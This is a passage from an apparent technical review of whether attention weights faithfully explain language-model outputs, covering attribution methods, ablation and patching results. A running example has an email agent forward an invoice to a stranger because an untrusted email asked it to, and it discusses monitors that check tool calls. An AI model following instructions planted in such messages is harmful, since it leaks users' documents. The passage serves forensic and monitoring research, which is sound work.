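The simple classifier performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the original weights were not arbitrary. It performed much worse with the alternative weights, except on the anemia task.

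But results from the second model also partly confirmed Jain and Wallace's claim. On IMDB it reached an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original, with substantially different attention. On SST its attention could change almost without limit and performance barely fell. But on the diabetes task, making the attention almost as different as possible lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. In a later summary, AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), the two researchers warned against judging attention the same way for all models.

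### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides argued mainly from experiments. But part of their disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace held that the words "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

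The earlier example of two emails supports this answer. If either email alone would have made the agent forward the invoice, an explanation that names only one is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction might have several good explanations, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them.

Part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence, however, applies only to plausible explanations, several of which can coexist. They conceded that demanding a unique explanation makes sense if the weights are meant to show which inputs were responsible. The investigator in the invoice case wants to know which inputs were responsible, so this part of the defence does not help there.

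Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its explanations should also be similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Neither assumption is safe, because different computations can produce the same output.

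The objection to artificial weights is strong against the claim that the recorded weights are arbitrary, but weaker when the question is whether they influenced the model's output. Ablation also puts a model into a state it would not have reached by itself, and researchers still learn from the result. If moving a head's attention from the stranger's email to a newsletter leaves the forwarding call just as likely, the record of that head is still accurate, but the call did not depend on where the head attended.

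*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate its link to the output from the rest of the model. This argument goes too far, because activation patching can change an attention weight and leave every earlier step untouched. The result is causal evidence about that weight, although it doesn't show what would have made the model compute a different one.

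### Does attention have to agree with gradients?

Both sides treated low agreement with gradients as evidence against attention. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested this premise by comparing several other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, with attention and with one another. They used a recurrent model and DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they used rollout to trace attention back to the words.

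| Average Kendall's $\tau$ | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

In the recurrent model, attention agreed less with the other methods than they did with each other, much as Jain and Wallace had found. In the transformer, no method agreed well with any other, so low agreement is not unique to attention. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to grade explanations. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) recommend checking explanations against human intuition for the task, but that would test only whether the explanations are plausible.

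Kendall's $\tau$ also gives most of its weight to words that don't matter. Suppose two words decide the verdict on a 179-word review, and attention ranks those two first, in the right order, and the other 177 in random order. Only 355 of the 15,931 pairs include a decisive word, so the expected $\tau$ is about 0.02. That score would look like complete failure, even though attention ranked both decisive words correctly.

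Jain and Wallace recognised this problem but replied that irrelevant words should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and they didn't. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure effects on the output and so might agree even about the order of words with tiny effects. Jain and Wallace allowed that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words. For an investigator, finding the source that mattered most is more important than ranking the irrelevant ones.

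A conflict between attention and deletion results is harder to dismiss than one between attention and gradients, because deletion measures influence directly. If attention ranks the email first but deleting it has no effect, the investigator needs to find a reason, such as a second email with the same instruction, before relying on the attention record.

### Words or vectors?

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights matched the importance of words, while Serrano and Smith tested whether they matched the importance of the vectors at those words. In a recurrent model, the weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may describe much of the review.

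Serrano and Smith's comparison of designs suggests that this mixing matters a great deal. In models that attend to individual words, the decision changed after far fewer weights were removed if each word's vector drew only on close neighbours, rather than on the whole text through a recurrent network. It changed after fewer still if the vector drew on no other word. The recurrent network had apparently spread the evidence across many positions, so plenty of it remained after the highest weights were deleted.

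Mixing is only part of the explanation. Even when the test covered only vectors, attention did worse than gradients in all 16 models that mixed words. An investigator who claimed only that attention ranks positions, rather than that it points to words, would describe the record more accurately but would still have a poor ranking.

### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had skipped the obvious question of why anyone would use attention to find which input words mattered to a prediction. Researchers had already designed saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and deletion, for that purpose, and were even testing attention by comparing it with gradients. Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone who trusted gradients enough to use them as the standard would not simply use them.

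They considered convenience a weak reason to use attention as an explanation, since computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bibal and colleagues reply that a model learns attention anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as an explanation. This gives a reason to hope that attention can explain a model's output, but no evidence that it does.

Bastings and Filippova's argument is hard to answer when an investigator has access to the model and plenty of time. It is less decisive for a monitor that has to check each tool call before it runs, because gradients, unlike attention, require a backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge that saliency methods are limited, since a list of scores for separate words can't fully describe how a model combined them.

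### Attention has no sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it doesn't show whether text supported an action or opposed it. Suppose the standing instructions in the invoice case include the line "never send documents to outside addresses". A head might attend strongly to this line and make forwarding less likely as a result, but on a heat map the line would look just like the email that asked for the invoice.

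Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They took the input item $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value and removed it, then recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means the item supported the answer. An explanation fails the test if its score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention fails the test whenever removing the item with the most attention makes the model more confident. Liu, Li and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an item, since any one of them might create unnatural input.

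They also multiplied attention by its gradient, and tried using only the gradient's sign or only its size. The table gives the share of failures on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention with the gradient's sign | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention times the gradient's size | 15% | 7% | 25% |
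| Attention times the full gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

On Yelp, attention alone was wrong about the direction of its top item almost a third of the time. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient halved the failures because it picked different items, even though it added no sign. Multiplying by the full gradient, which includes the sign, picked the same items and cut the failures from 15% to 2%. Attention alone therefore often picked a poor item and also could not show which way the item pushed the prediction.

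Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector also gives a score with no sign, and this method was among the worst performers in the test. The other common measures of faithfulness barely detected these failures, so a method can score well on them and still present input that counted against the model's output as a reason for it.

### What carries over to transformers

The problem of the missing sign applies fully to transformers. Liu, Li and colleagues included two transformers that answer questions about images, and most methods failed more often on these than on simpler models. Adding layers to the text classifiers also tended to increase the failures. The problem of mixed words applies to transformers too, because a vector beyond the first layer no longer stands for one word, whereas each vector in the averaging model did.

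Studies of transformers have also found that larger attention weights do not always mean greater importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes early ablation studies in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

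The finding that shuffling the attention weights hardly matters depended much more on the use of recurrent networks. According to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues found that these networks often produce very similar vectors at every position, so changing the weights barely changes the weighted sum. A recurrent network also carries information between positions without attention, which a transformer cannot do.

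Replacing learned attention weights with equal ones reduces accuracy more in a transformer than in a recurrent model. When Neely and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, equal weights reduced the recurrent model's accuracy from 66.7% to 65.9% and that of DistilBERT, a transformer, from 77.9% to 59.9%. The effect also depends on the task, since DistilBERT lost only about one percentage point on film reviews. An agent choosing a tool has to relate a request to tool descriptions and earlier results, which is probably closer to comparing two sentences than to judging a review. Wiegreffe and Pinter discarded the news tasks because the models did not need attention for them. That reason is therefore unlikely to apply to agents.

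Many of the original tests also need changes before they can be used on models that generate text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers. It instead shifts attention inside models that generate text and checks whether their behaviour changes as predicted. Serrano and Smith warned that checking whether a decision flips is too crude when a model has thousands of possible next words, because almost any change might flip it. Measuring the log probability of the recorded tool call avoids that problem.

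Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights is the easiest to adapt to a single action. An investigator can't retrain the agent's model, but can replace the recorded weights of a few heads with equal weights and measure how much the probability of the forwarding call changes. If the probability stays the same, the pattern in those heads did not matter to the call, however strongly they attended to the stranger's email. If it falls, the pattern mattered, but the investigator would still have to change the email to find out whether its content was the reason.

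## How well attention predicts influence in current language models

The text classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one set of attention weights for each text, while a current language model has a separate set for each head, often more than a thousand in all. Researchers have compared these weights with the measured effects of deletion and patching. The results range from close agreement to almost none, depending on which heads the researchers read, what task the model was doing and how they scored the comparison.

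### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use attention weights as raw data for predicting what deletion would do. Their method, AT2, gives each head one coefficient, $\theta_{\ell h}$. It scores a source by multiplying the attention mass from each head by that head's coefficient and adding up the results:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, M_{\ell h}(s).$$

A weighted sum over heads with equal coefficients would rank sources the same way as the plain average. Suppose one head gives a stranger's email 0.30 and a newsletter 0.05, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.60. The plain averages are 0.20 for the email and about 0.33 for the newsletter, so the newsletter ranks first. With coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the email scores 0.28 and the newsletter about 0.11, so the email ranks first.

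Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients through experiments on the model itself, using 2,000 examples of text it had written in response to a prompt. They hid about half of the context's tokens, chosen at random, from every head and recorded how probable the model's original sentence still was. They did this 32 times per example, then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens tracked that probability as closely as possible. The experiments take about 64,000 forward passes, but only have to be run once per model. Scoring a new output then takes less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

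AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied documents, and on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which reasons in writing before it answers. Each dataset supplied 400 test examples, and performance was measured by the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 beat both plain averaging and gradient sizes in every test. It did about as well as a ContextCite-style fit, which must be redone for every example with at least 32 runs each time.

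The clearest evidence that calibration matters comes from Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly and, in one example, gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2, which learns a coefficient for each attention head, did well using the same attention weights, so the weights contained information about influence that was lost in averaging over heads. The useful heads also differed between models. Phi's largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while those of the other two models were spread more evenly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

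AT2's coefficients are fitted to reward correlation within each example, so its scores rank the sources in one context but don't measure the size of any source's effect. The stranger's email could rank first even if deleting it would barely change the forwarding call. Each head also has the same coefficient in every context, so AT2 gives its attention the same weight whether the head attends to a request in one context or a prohibition in another.

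The top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score test AT2 with the same kind of experiment used to train it, so its results should be read with the same caution as ContextCite's. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) used a measure that accounts for the model's prior knowledge, and this measure ranked attribution methods differently from these two scores, particularly on two Qwen models.

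In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured answer quality instead of deletion effects. They kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer 4,000 questions again. The answers improved, and by more than when they chose the passages by plain averaging or by a 32-run fit. This is evidence that the scores are useful, though a passage that helps a model answer correctly is not always the one that influenced its original answer.

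### The same method on images

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to four models that write out their reasoning about images. They divided each image into regions such as objects and blocks of text, hid random sets of regions, and learned one coefficient per attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 random sets each. The table gives the average linear datamodeling score across five kinds of task.

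| Score | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.1V | MiMo-VL | Cosmos-Reason1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gradient of the input | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Random scores reached about 0.3 on this measure, where unrelated rankings should score about zero, so the other figures are inflated. Averaged attention covered only about a quarter of the distance from that random baseline to the learned coefficients. It also did worse on the top-5 drop. Hiding the five regions with the most averaged attention lowered the log probability by 0.29 to 0.35, while hiding the five that the learned method chose lowered it by about 1.0.

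The learned method took about 0.02 seconds for every ten tokens the model wrote, while the gradient methods took more than two seconds. A monitor could therefore run the learned method while an agent is still reasoning.

### Attention beside gradients

Gradients clearly beat averaged attention in that study, but lost to it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026). Each method ranked the input tokens by importance to the correct next token. One test blanked out the top-ranked tokens, which should make the correct token less likely. A second test blanked out all the other tokens, which should leave its probability high. The table gives the second result minus the first, each summarised over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

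| Method | Completing a fact | Question on a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average of layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

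Averaged attention beat all three gradient methods on every task, though only narrowly on film reviews. On SQuAD, it came close to the new method. The answer to a SQuAD question is usually in one short stretch of the passage, and the model has to retrieve it, so attention points almost directly to the words that matter. In film reviews, the evidence is scattered over many words, and the best attention score was only about 40% of the new method's. Rollout did worse than random on facts, which adds to the earlier evidence against using it on models that generate text.

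Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) starts from the vector that favours the correct token and carries it backwards through the network, using one forward and one backward pass. It follows the values that heads copy, the queries and keys that set the attention weights, and the feedforward blocks, so it uses the attention pattern but corrects for what later layers do with the information. Because it explains a token's score rather than its probability, it misses parts of the model that work by lowering the scores of competing tokens.

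Jantsch and colleagues developed LTP themselves, so its stronger results need more independent confirmation than the attention results, which they included only for comparison. They checked LTP against full activation patching on 200 examples of a task where the model works out which of two people receives something. Across all 1,024 heads, the two methods' effect sizes correlated at 0.80, and they shared 14 of their top 20 heads. On SQuAD, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. For an investigator who can run a backward pass, LTP is therefore a better option than raw attention, and it needs only modest compute.

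Some published comparisons are less reliable because they let methods keep different amounts of text. A common test of an attribution keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how far the output changes. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more words, and the output stays closer to the original. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this can make random scores look better than attention or integrated gradients. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. Random scores earned 0.132 on the test, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.052 for attention.

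Their remedy is to raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

They then repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, using a Llama model and a Mistral model on five datasets. When they kept the words each method favoured, last-layer attention averaged 0.49 on one model and 0.46 on the other. Four gradient methods scored about the same, from 0.46 to 0.51, and random scoring got 0.43 and 0.37. Attention was therefore somewhat better than chance, and about as good as gradients, at picking out words that were enough to preserve the output.

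Removing the favoured words gave a weaker result. Attention averaged 0.77 on one model and 0.51 on the other, against 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. The 0.77 depends heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where attention did much worse than random. Without that dataset, attention would average 0.57 on that model, against 0.50 for random scores. Most methods, including attention, beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about a half, so none of them was good at picking out a few decisive words.

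### A position that mattered but received little attention

Attention clearly fails to predict influence in a small transformer that Konda (2026) trained for *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. The transformer reads 128 numbers about a curve, one per position, and classifies the rank as 0 or 1 with about 99% accuracy. The number at each prime position comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo that prime, and these numbers largely determine the others.

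Konda trained 50 such models and found that all of them attended more to prime positions than to the rest. This pattern roughly fits the task, because the primes carry the independent information. To find out which positions mattered most, Konda took one representative model and 200 pairs of curves, with one curve of each rank in every pair. Konda then used patching to replace the model's internal values at one position with those from the other curve in the pair.

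| Position | Effect of patching | Attention from one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention from this head. Position 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten most influential positions, so someone relying on the attention record would have identified the wrong prime as the most influential. Positions 9, 25 and 26, which are not prime, were also among the ten most influential despite receiving negligible attention.

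The table shows attention from a single head, but Konda found that positions 11 and 13 also received the most attention overall. No single position had a large effect, because the model combines many small pieces of evidence. It does this mostly in the second layer's feedforward block, whose direct contribution to the output was on average 7.5 times that of an individual head. The result shows that attention can identify the right kind of input and still get the most important one wrong. The model has only about 500,000 parameters and does not process language, so the result does not show how often attention fails in an agent.

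In large language models, too, an individual head's attention can be a poor guide to its influence. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied how four models use context to resolve ambiguous words. Across 50 kinds of ambiguity, the average attention a head gave to the relevant words did not necessarily relate to how well the model translated. They suggest that the models have redundant heads, so a head can attend to the right word while others already supply the same information.

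### Heads that attended to the right item

Attention predicted influence much better in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, where Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of items followed by a question such as which one is a fruit. They searched for attention heads that carried the question's criterion, choosing them by their effect on the answer without looking at their attention patterns.

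The experiment used two prompts. For example, the first might ask for the fruit in one list, and the second for the vehicle in another list that also contains a fruit. Sharma and colleagues saved the chosen heads' queries from the last position of the first prompt and inserted them into the second. The heads' attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit, and in 86% of cases the model's preferred item also changed to the fruit. Because only the queries had changed, the heads must have been carrying the criterion "is a fruit" and using it to find a matching item.

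Blocking 79 of these heads, under 2% of the total, from drawing on anything except the start token cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Blocking the same number of random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. Swapping the keys of two items moved both the heads' attention and the model's choice to the wrong item in 78% of cases.

The chosen heads consistently attended to the items that met the criterion, so a picture of their attention would have been a good explanation in this case. But most of the evidence for that comes from the patching. Attention patterns alone could not have shown that these heads mattered and that others with tidy patterns did not.

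The success was also limited to narrow conditions. Sharma and colleagues searched for heads separately for each task. Blocking the heads they found for counting matching items still left accuracy at 90%, and blocking those they found for saying whether a match was present left it at 99%. The heads they found with questions about kinds of object had almost no influence when the model had to find words that rhyme. The order of the text mattered even more, since inserting the saved queries almost never changed the answer when the question came before the list.

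Sharma and colleagues traced this change to a different strategy. When the question comes before the items, the model can check each item as it processes it and store a mark at that item's position. To test this, they placed the mark on an item that met neither of the two criteria, and the model usually chose that item. At the end of a prompt that puts the question first, the model only has to find the marked item, so attention at that point may show which item it picked but not the comparison that led to the choice.

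The invoice case resembles this second arrangement because the user's request comes before the emails. While reading the stranger's message, the model could have marked it as something to act on. If so, the attention weights just before the tool call would show the model attending to the message, but the decisive comparison would have happened earlier, at the message's own positions.

### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

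When only the provider can read a model's attention weights, an investigator might run the agent's log through an open model and hope that its attention, or at least its response to deletions, matches the closed model's. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log odds between the two answers changed. They then did the same with 10,000 single-word deletions. Agreement between two models is $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The table gives the median $r^2$ across pairs of models, with attention figures for open models only.

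| What the two models agree on | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer (log odds) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effect of deletion | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.816 |
| Maximum attention | 0.859 | 0.602 |

When the analysis moved from sentences to words, agreement between models on deletion effects fell by more than half, but their agreement on average attention and rollout fell only slightly. Two models can therefore attend to almost the same words while depending on different ones. Matching attention in an open and a closed model would give an investigator little reason to conclude that the same text influenced both.

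Some of the drop for single words may be noise, because deleting one word usually changes very little. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found a similar problem with integrated gradients on two recent models. The scores agreed less well with ablation when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores that noise could easily reorder. For sentences, Chlenski and colleagues estimated an agreement of about 0.175 for pure noise and at least 0.913 for repeated measurements of the same model. The median of 0.451 is far from both.

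One model's attention barely predicted another model's deletion effects. The median $r^2$ was between 0.002 and 0.005 on the yes-or-no questions for every method of combining the heads, and the highest for any pair was 0.063. Since the models' average attention was so similar, a model's attention would probably not have predicted its own deletion effects well either.

This result looks worse for attention than it is, because deleting a sentence can raise or lower the log odds, whereas attention weights have no sign. If a model attends equally to a sentence that supports "yes" and to one that supports "no", its attention weights can identify both as influential but cannot predict their opposite effects on the log odds. AT2's task was easier in this respect, because the aim was to find text that made a given output more likely, and most influential text does. The low $r^2$ is strong evidence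 that attention cannot predict which answer a sentence favours, but weaker evidence that it fails to identify important sentences.

The results also depended on how attention heads were combined. Average and maximum attention agreed fairly well with each other, but rollout was almost unrelated to either, with an $r^2$ of at most 0.054. All of them were stable from model to model, so an investigator cannot use stability to decide which one to trust.

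Deletion results from an open model were a better guide, but only for some prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the two models had the same most influential sentence in 82% of cases, compared with 29% by chance and 63% from picking the sentence that shared the most words. On the remaining prompts, the match rate fell to 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where it was a good substitute.

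An investigator doesn't need a substitute for GPT-4o, because its interface returned log probabilities, which allowed deletion tests on the model itself. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models' interfaces returned none. An investigator who can still run an agent built on such a model could replay the step many times with and without the stranger's email and count how often the agent forwards the invoice. This takes many more runs, but it tests the model that acted.

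### When attention tracks influence

Attention predicted influence best when a model had to retrieve information from one place in its context, as on SQuAD and in the list questions, and worst when many inputs each contributed a little. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) compares the two cases more directly, using models that had one attention layer with concentrated weights and another with diffuse weights. Patching both layers together changed the output no more than patching the concentrated one alone, so the diffuse attention added nothing. About 47% of the difference between the two runs still travelled along the residual stream, bypassing both attention layers at that step.

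Concentrated attention does not by itself show that a head influences the model's output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, but disabling one had a large effect and disabling the other had almost none. If a single head in the agent's model puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the stranger's email, an investigator still has to disable or patch that head to learn whether it influenced the agent's action.

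Calibration against deletions reduces this problem, as long as the calibration examples resemble the action in question. Kang and colleagues tested how well their coefficients transferred between mathematics, science, documents, code and general images. Coefficients scored 0.70 to 0.74 when learned and tested on the same kind of task, and 0.53 to 0.65 when tested on a different kind, still above the score of about 0.40 for averaged attention. Training on a mixture of all five restored the full score. For an email agent, this suggests calibrating on a varied set of its own tool calls, including some that involve untrusted messages.

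The set should also include mistakes. Kang and colleagues learned their coefficients only from examples where the model reached the right answer. When a model was heading for a wrong answer, the predicted effects began to match the measured ones less closely after about the first fifth of its reasoning. Investigators usually examine an action because something has gone wrong, so a calibration based only on successes may be least accurate in those cases.

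## What attention shows about tool choices and earlier steps

An agent's mistakes are a hard test for an attention record, because the record has to explain a choice the request didn't justify. Chen collected mistakes by giving each of three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, 300 tool-choice tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The models picked a wrong tool in 198 of the 900 cases.

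In 80% of the cases where the model picked the wrong tool, the right tool's description received more attention from the last token of the prompt than any other description did, which suggests that the model had not overlooked it. A random guess would have found the right tool 21% of the time. The right tool received less attention than the tool the model picked in only 10% of the failures.

If the inbox agent archives a message it should have forwarded, the attention record may well highlight the forwarding tool's description. An investigator who took the most-attended description as the reason for the call would then be explaining a forwarding call, when the agent called the archiving tool.

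### What counted as a failure

The finding is less striking than it looks, because the models did not write their own calls in this test. For each tool, Chen's software fed the model the opening of a call to that tool and computed the average log probability of the opening's tokens. The tool with the highest average counted as the model's choice. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool in 92.9% of cases and made about 64 naming errors, compared with 198 in this test.

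Even if all 64 of those errors were among the 198 failures, the models produced the right tool name in the other 134 when they could write freely. The right tool had received the most attention in about 158 failures, so in at least 94 of these, attention agreed with what the model would have written, and only the forced scoring differed. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show how often attention points to the right tool when an agent actually calls the wrong one, which is what an investigator would want to know.

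When the models wrote freely, the margin between attention to the right tool's description and attention to the others separated successes from failures, but computing it requires knowing which tool was right.

### Changing the attention

Chen then tried to repair the failures by adding a constant $\delta$ to the attention scores of the right tool's description, in every head and layer, before the softmax. If the description had a share $a$ of a head's attention, its new share is

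$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{a\,e^{\delta} + 1 - a}.$$

The best-performing value was $\delta = 8$, which raises a share of 1% to about 97%. The table compares this repair with others on the same 900 cases.

| Change | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the right tool | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Vector added to the residual stream, pointing to the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |
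| Higher output score for the right tool's name | 59.1% | 0% |
| More attention to the right tool's description, but not its name | 43.9% | 38.7% |
| Right tool moved to the front of the prompt | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Right tool listed twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |

Moving the right tool to the front repaired 36 failures and broke 36 successes. Chen concludes that the fault lay in the "readout", the late step that turns information into a choice, not in how the prompt presented the tools. As further support, Chen reports that the attention boost and the added vector repaired largely the same failures. Of the failures that at least one method repaired, both repaired 86.5%. But this is weak evidence, because two unrelated methods that each repair 90.9% of the failures would overlap by about 83% by chance.

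The first three repairs in the table also push the model directly towards an answer that Chen already knew, so the comparison partly shows that strong hints work better than weak ones.

Chen argues that the 2019 objection that attention is not explanation does not apply here because the work manipulates attention instead of only reading it. This argument is partly right. Jain and Wallace found that they could often shuffle a classifier's attention weights without changing its prediction, whereas changing the attention here had a large effect. In synthetic tasks with six tools, raising $\delta$ from −12 to +12 increased the share of correct choices from 19% to 97%. At −12, the model can barely draw on the right tool's description, and it did about as well as random guessing. The model therefore needs to attend to a tool's description to choose that tool.

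None of this shows that the natural attention pattern reveals the cause of a choice. When Chen boosted a wrong tool, the probability of the right one fell to 0.02, so the boost works for whichever tool the experimenter selects. This shows what attention can do when forced to 97%, but it is little evidence of what attention did at 1%. A better test would change attention by amounts that occur naturally, for example by inserting the attention weights from a similar request that led to a different call.

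The strong boost also cut the share of correct tool names from 92.9% to 20% when the models wrote freely. A much gentler boost ($\delta = 2$, which turns 1% into about 7%) repaired 67% of the naming errors and broke 4% of the correct names. It didn't help with the call's arguments (the stranger's address is one in the invoice case), because it broke as large a share of correct calls as it repaired of incorrect ones.

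There is better evidence that natural attention contains useful information. When the model was unsure between its two best candidates, Chen's rule chose, from the three most probable tools, the one whose description received the most attention. The rule can be applied without knowing the right answer. It raised accuracy under forced scoring from 78.0% to 89.9%, correcting 128 wrong choices and making 21 correct ones wrong. This is still below the 92.9% that the models reached by writing freely, and on scripted multi-step airline tasks the rule lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. These results also don't show an investigator why a model chose a tool, because a description can receive attention for suiting the request, whether or not the model goes on to choose that tool.

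### Reading hidden states instead

The residual stream at a position, often called the hidden state, might reveal a choice that attention patterns don't show. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded this vector at the last token of the prompt for two or three requests per tool, then averaged each tool's vectors into one "tool vector". They predicted the tool for a new request by finding the tool vector closest to the new hidden state.

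When a request was almost equally close to two tool vectors, the model was more likely to call the wrong tool. Across four models, this near-tie predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. It could be measured before the model wrote anything and without knowing the right tool. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the estimates are rough.

Chen compared attention with a classifier trained on hidden states, with mixed results. On synthetic tasks, the classifier predicted failures with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 on two models, against 0.92 and 0.57 for the attention margin. On the leaderboard tasks, attention scored higher on one model (0.90 against 0.74) and slightly lower on another (0.82 against 0.86). The comparison is somewhat biased towards attention, because Chen read the attention from the finished call and the hidden state from before it.

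Like attention, a hidden state can contain information about a tool without causing the model to choose it. Wu and colleagues found that a separate program that saw only the user's request could identify the right tool about as well as one could from the hidden state, so the hidden state might have reflected only the topic of the request. To test whether it also affected the choice, they added the difference between two tool vectors to the hidden state. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs they tried, while random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. It never worked on near-synonyms such as "send email" and "send message", whose tool vectors are almost parallel.

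Wu and colleagues found that in one of Google's Gemma models, the last prompt token attended to the tool names mostly in late layers. They called this correlational and used activation patching to find the attention heads that affected the choice of tool. The two heads with the largest effects were in the middle of the network, so someone guided only by attention to the tool names would probably have searched the wrong layers.

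An investigator may be more interested in how one tool call led to another. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested whether hidden states contain that information. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a shop and labelled two calls as linked if a string of at least four characters from the earlier call's output reappeared in the later call's arguments. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these links from the hidden states at the two calls.

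| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Order of the calls | 0.792 |
| Order of the calls and names of the tools | 0.823 |
| Hidden states | 0.869 |

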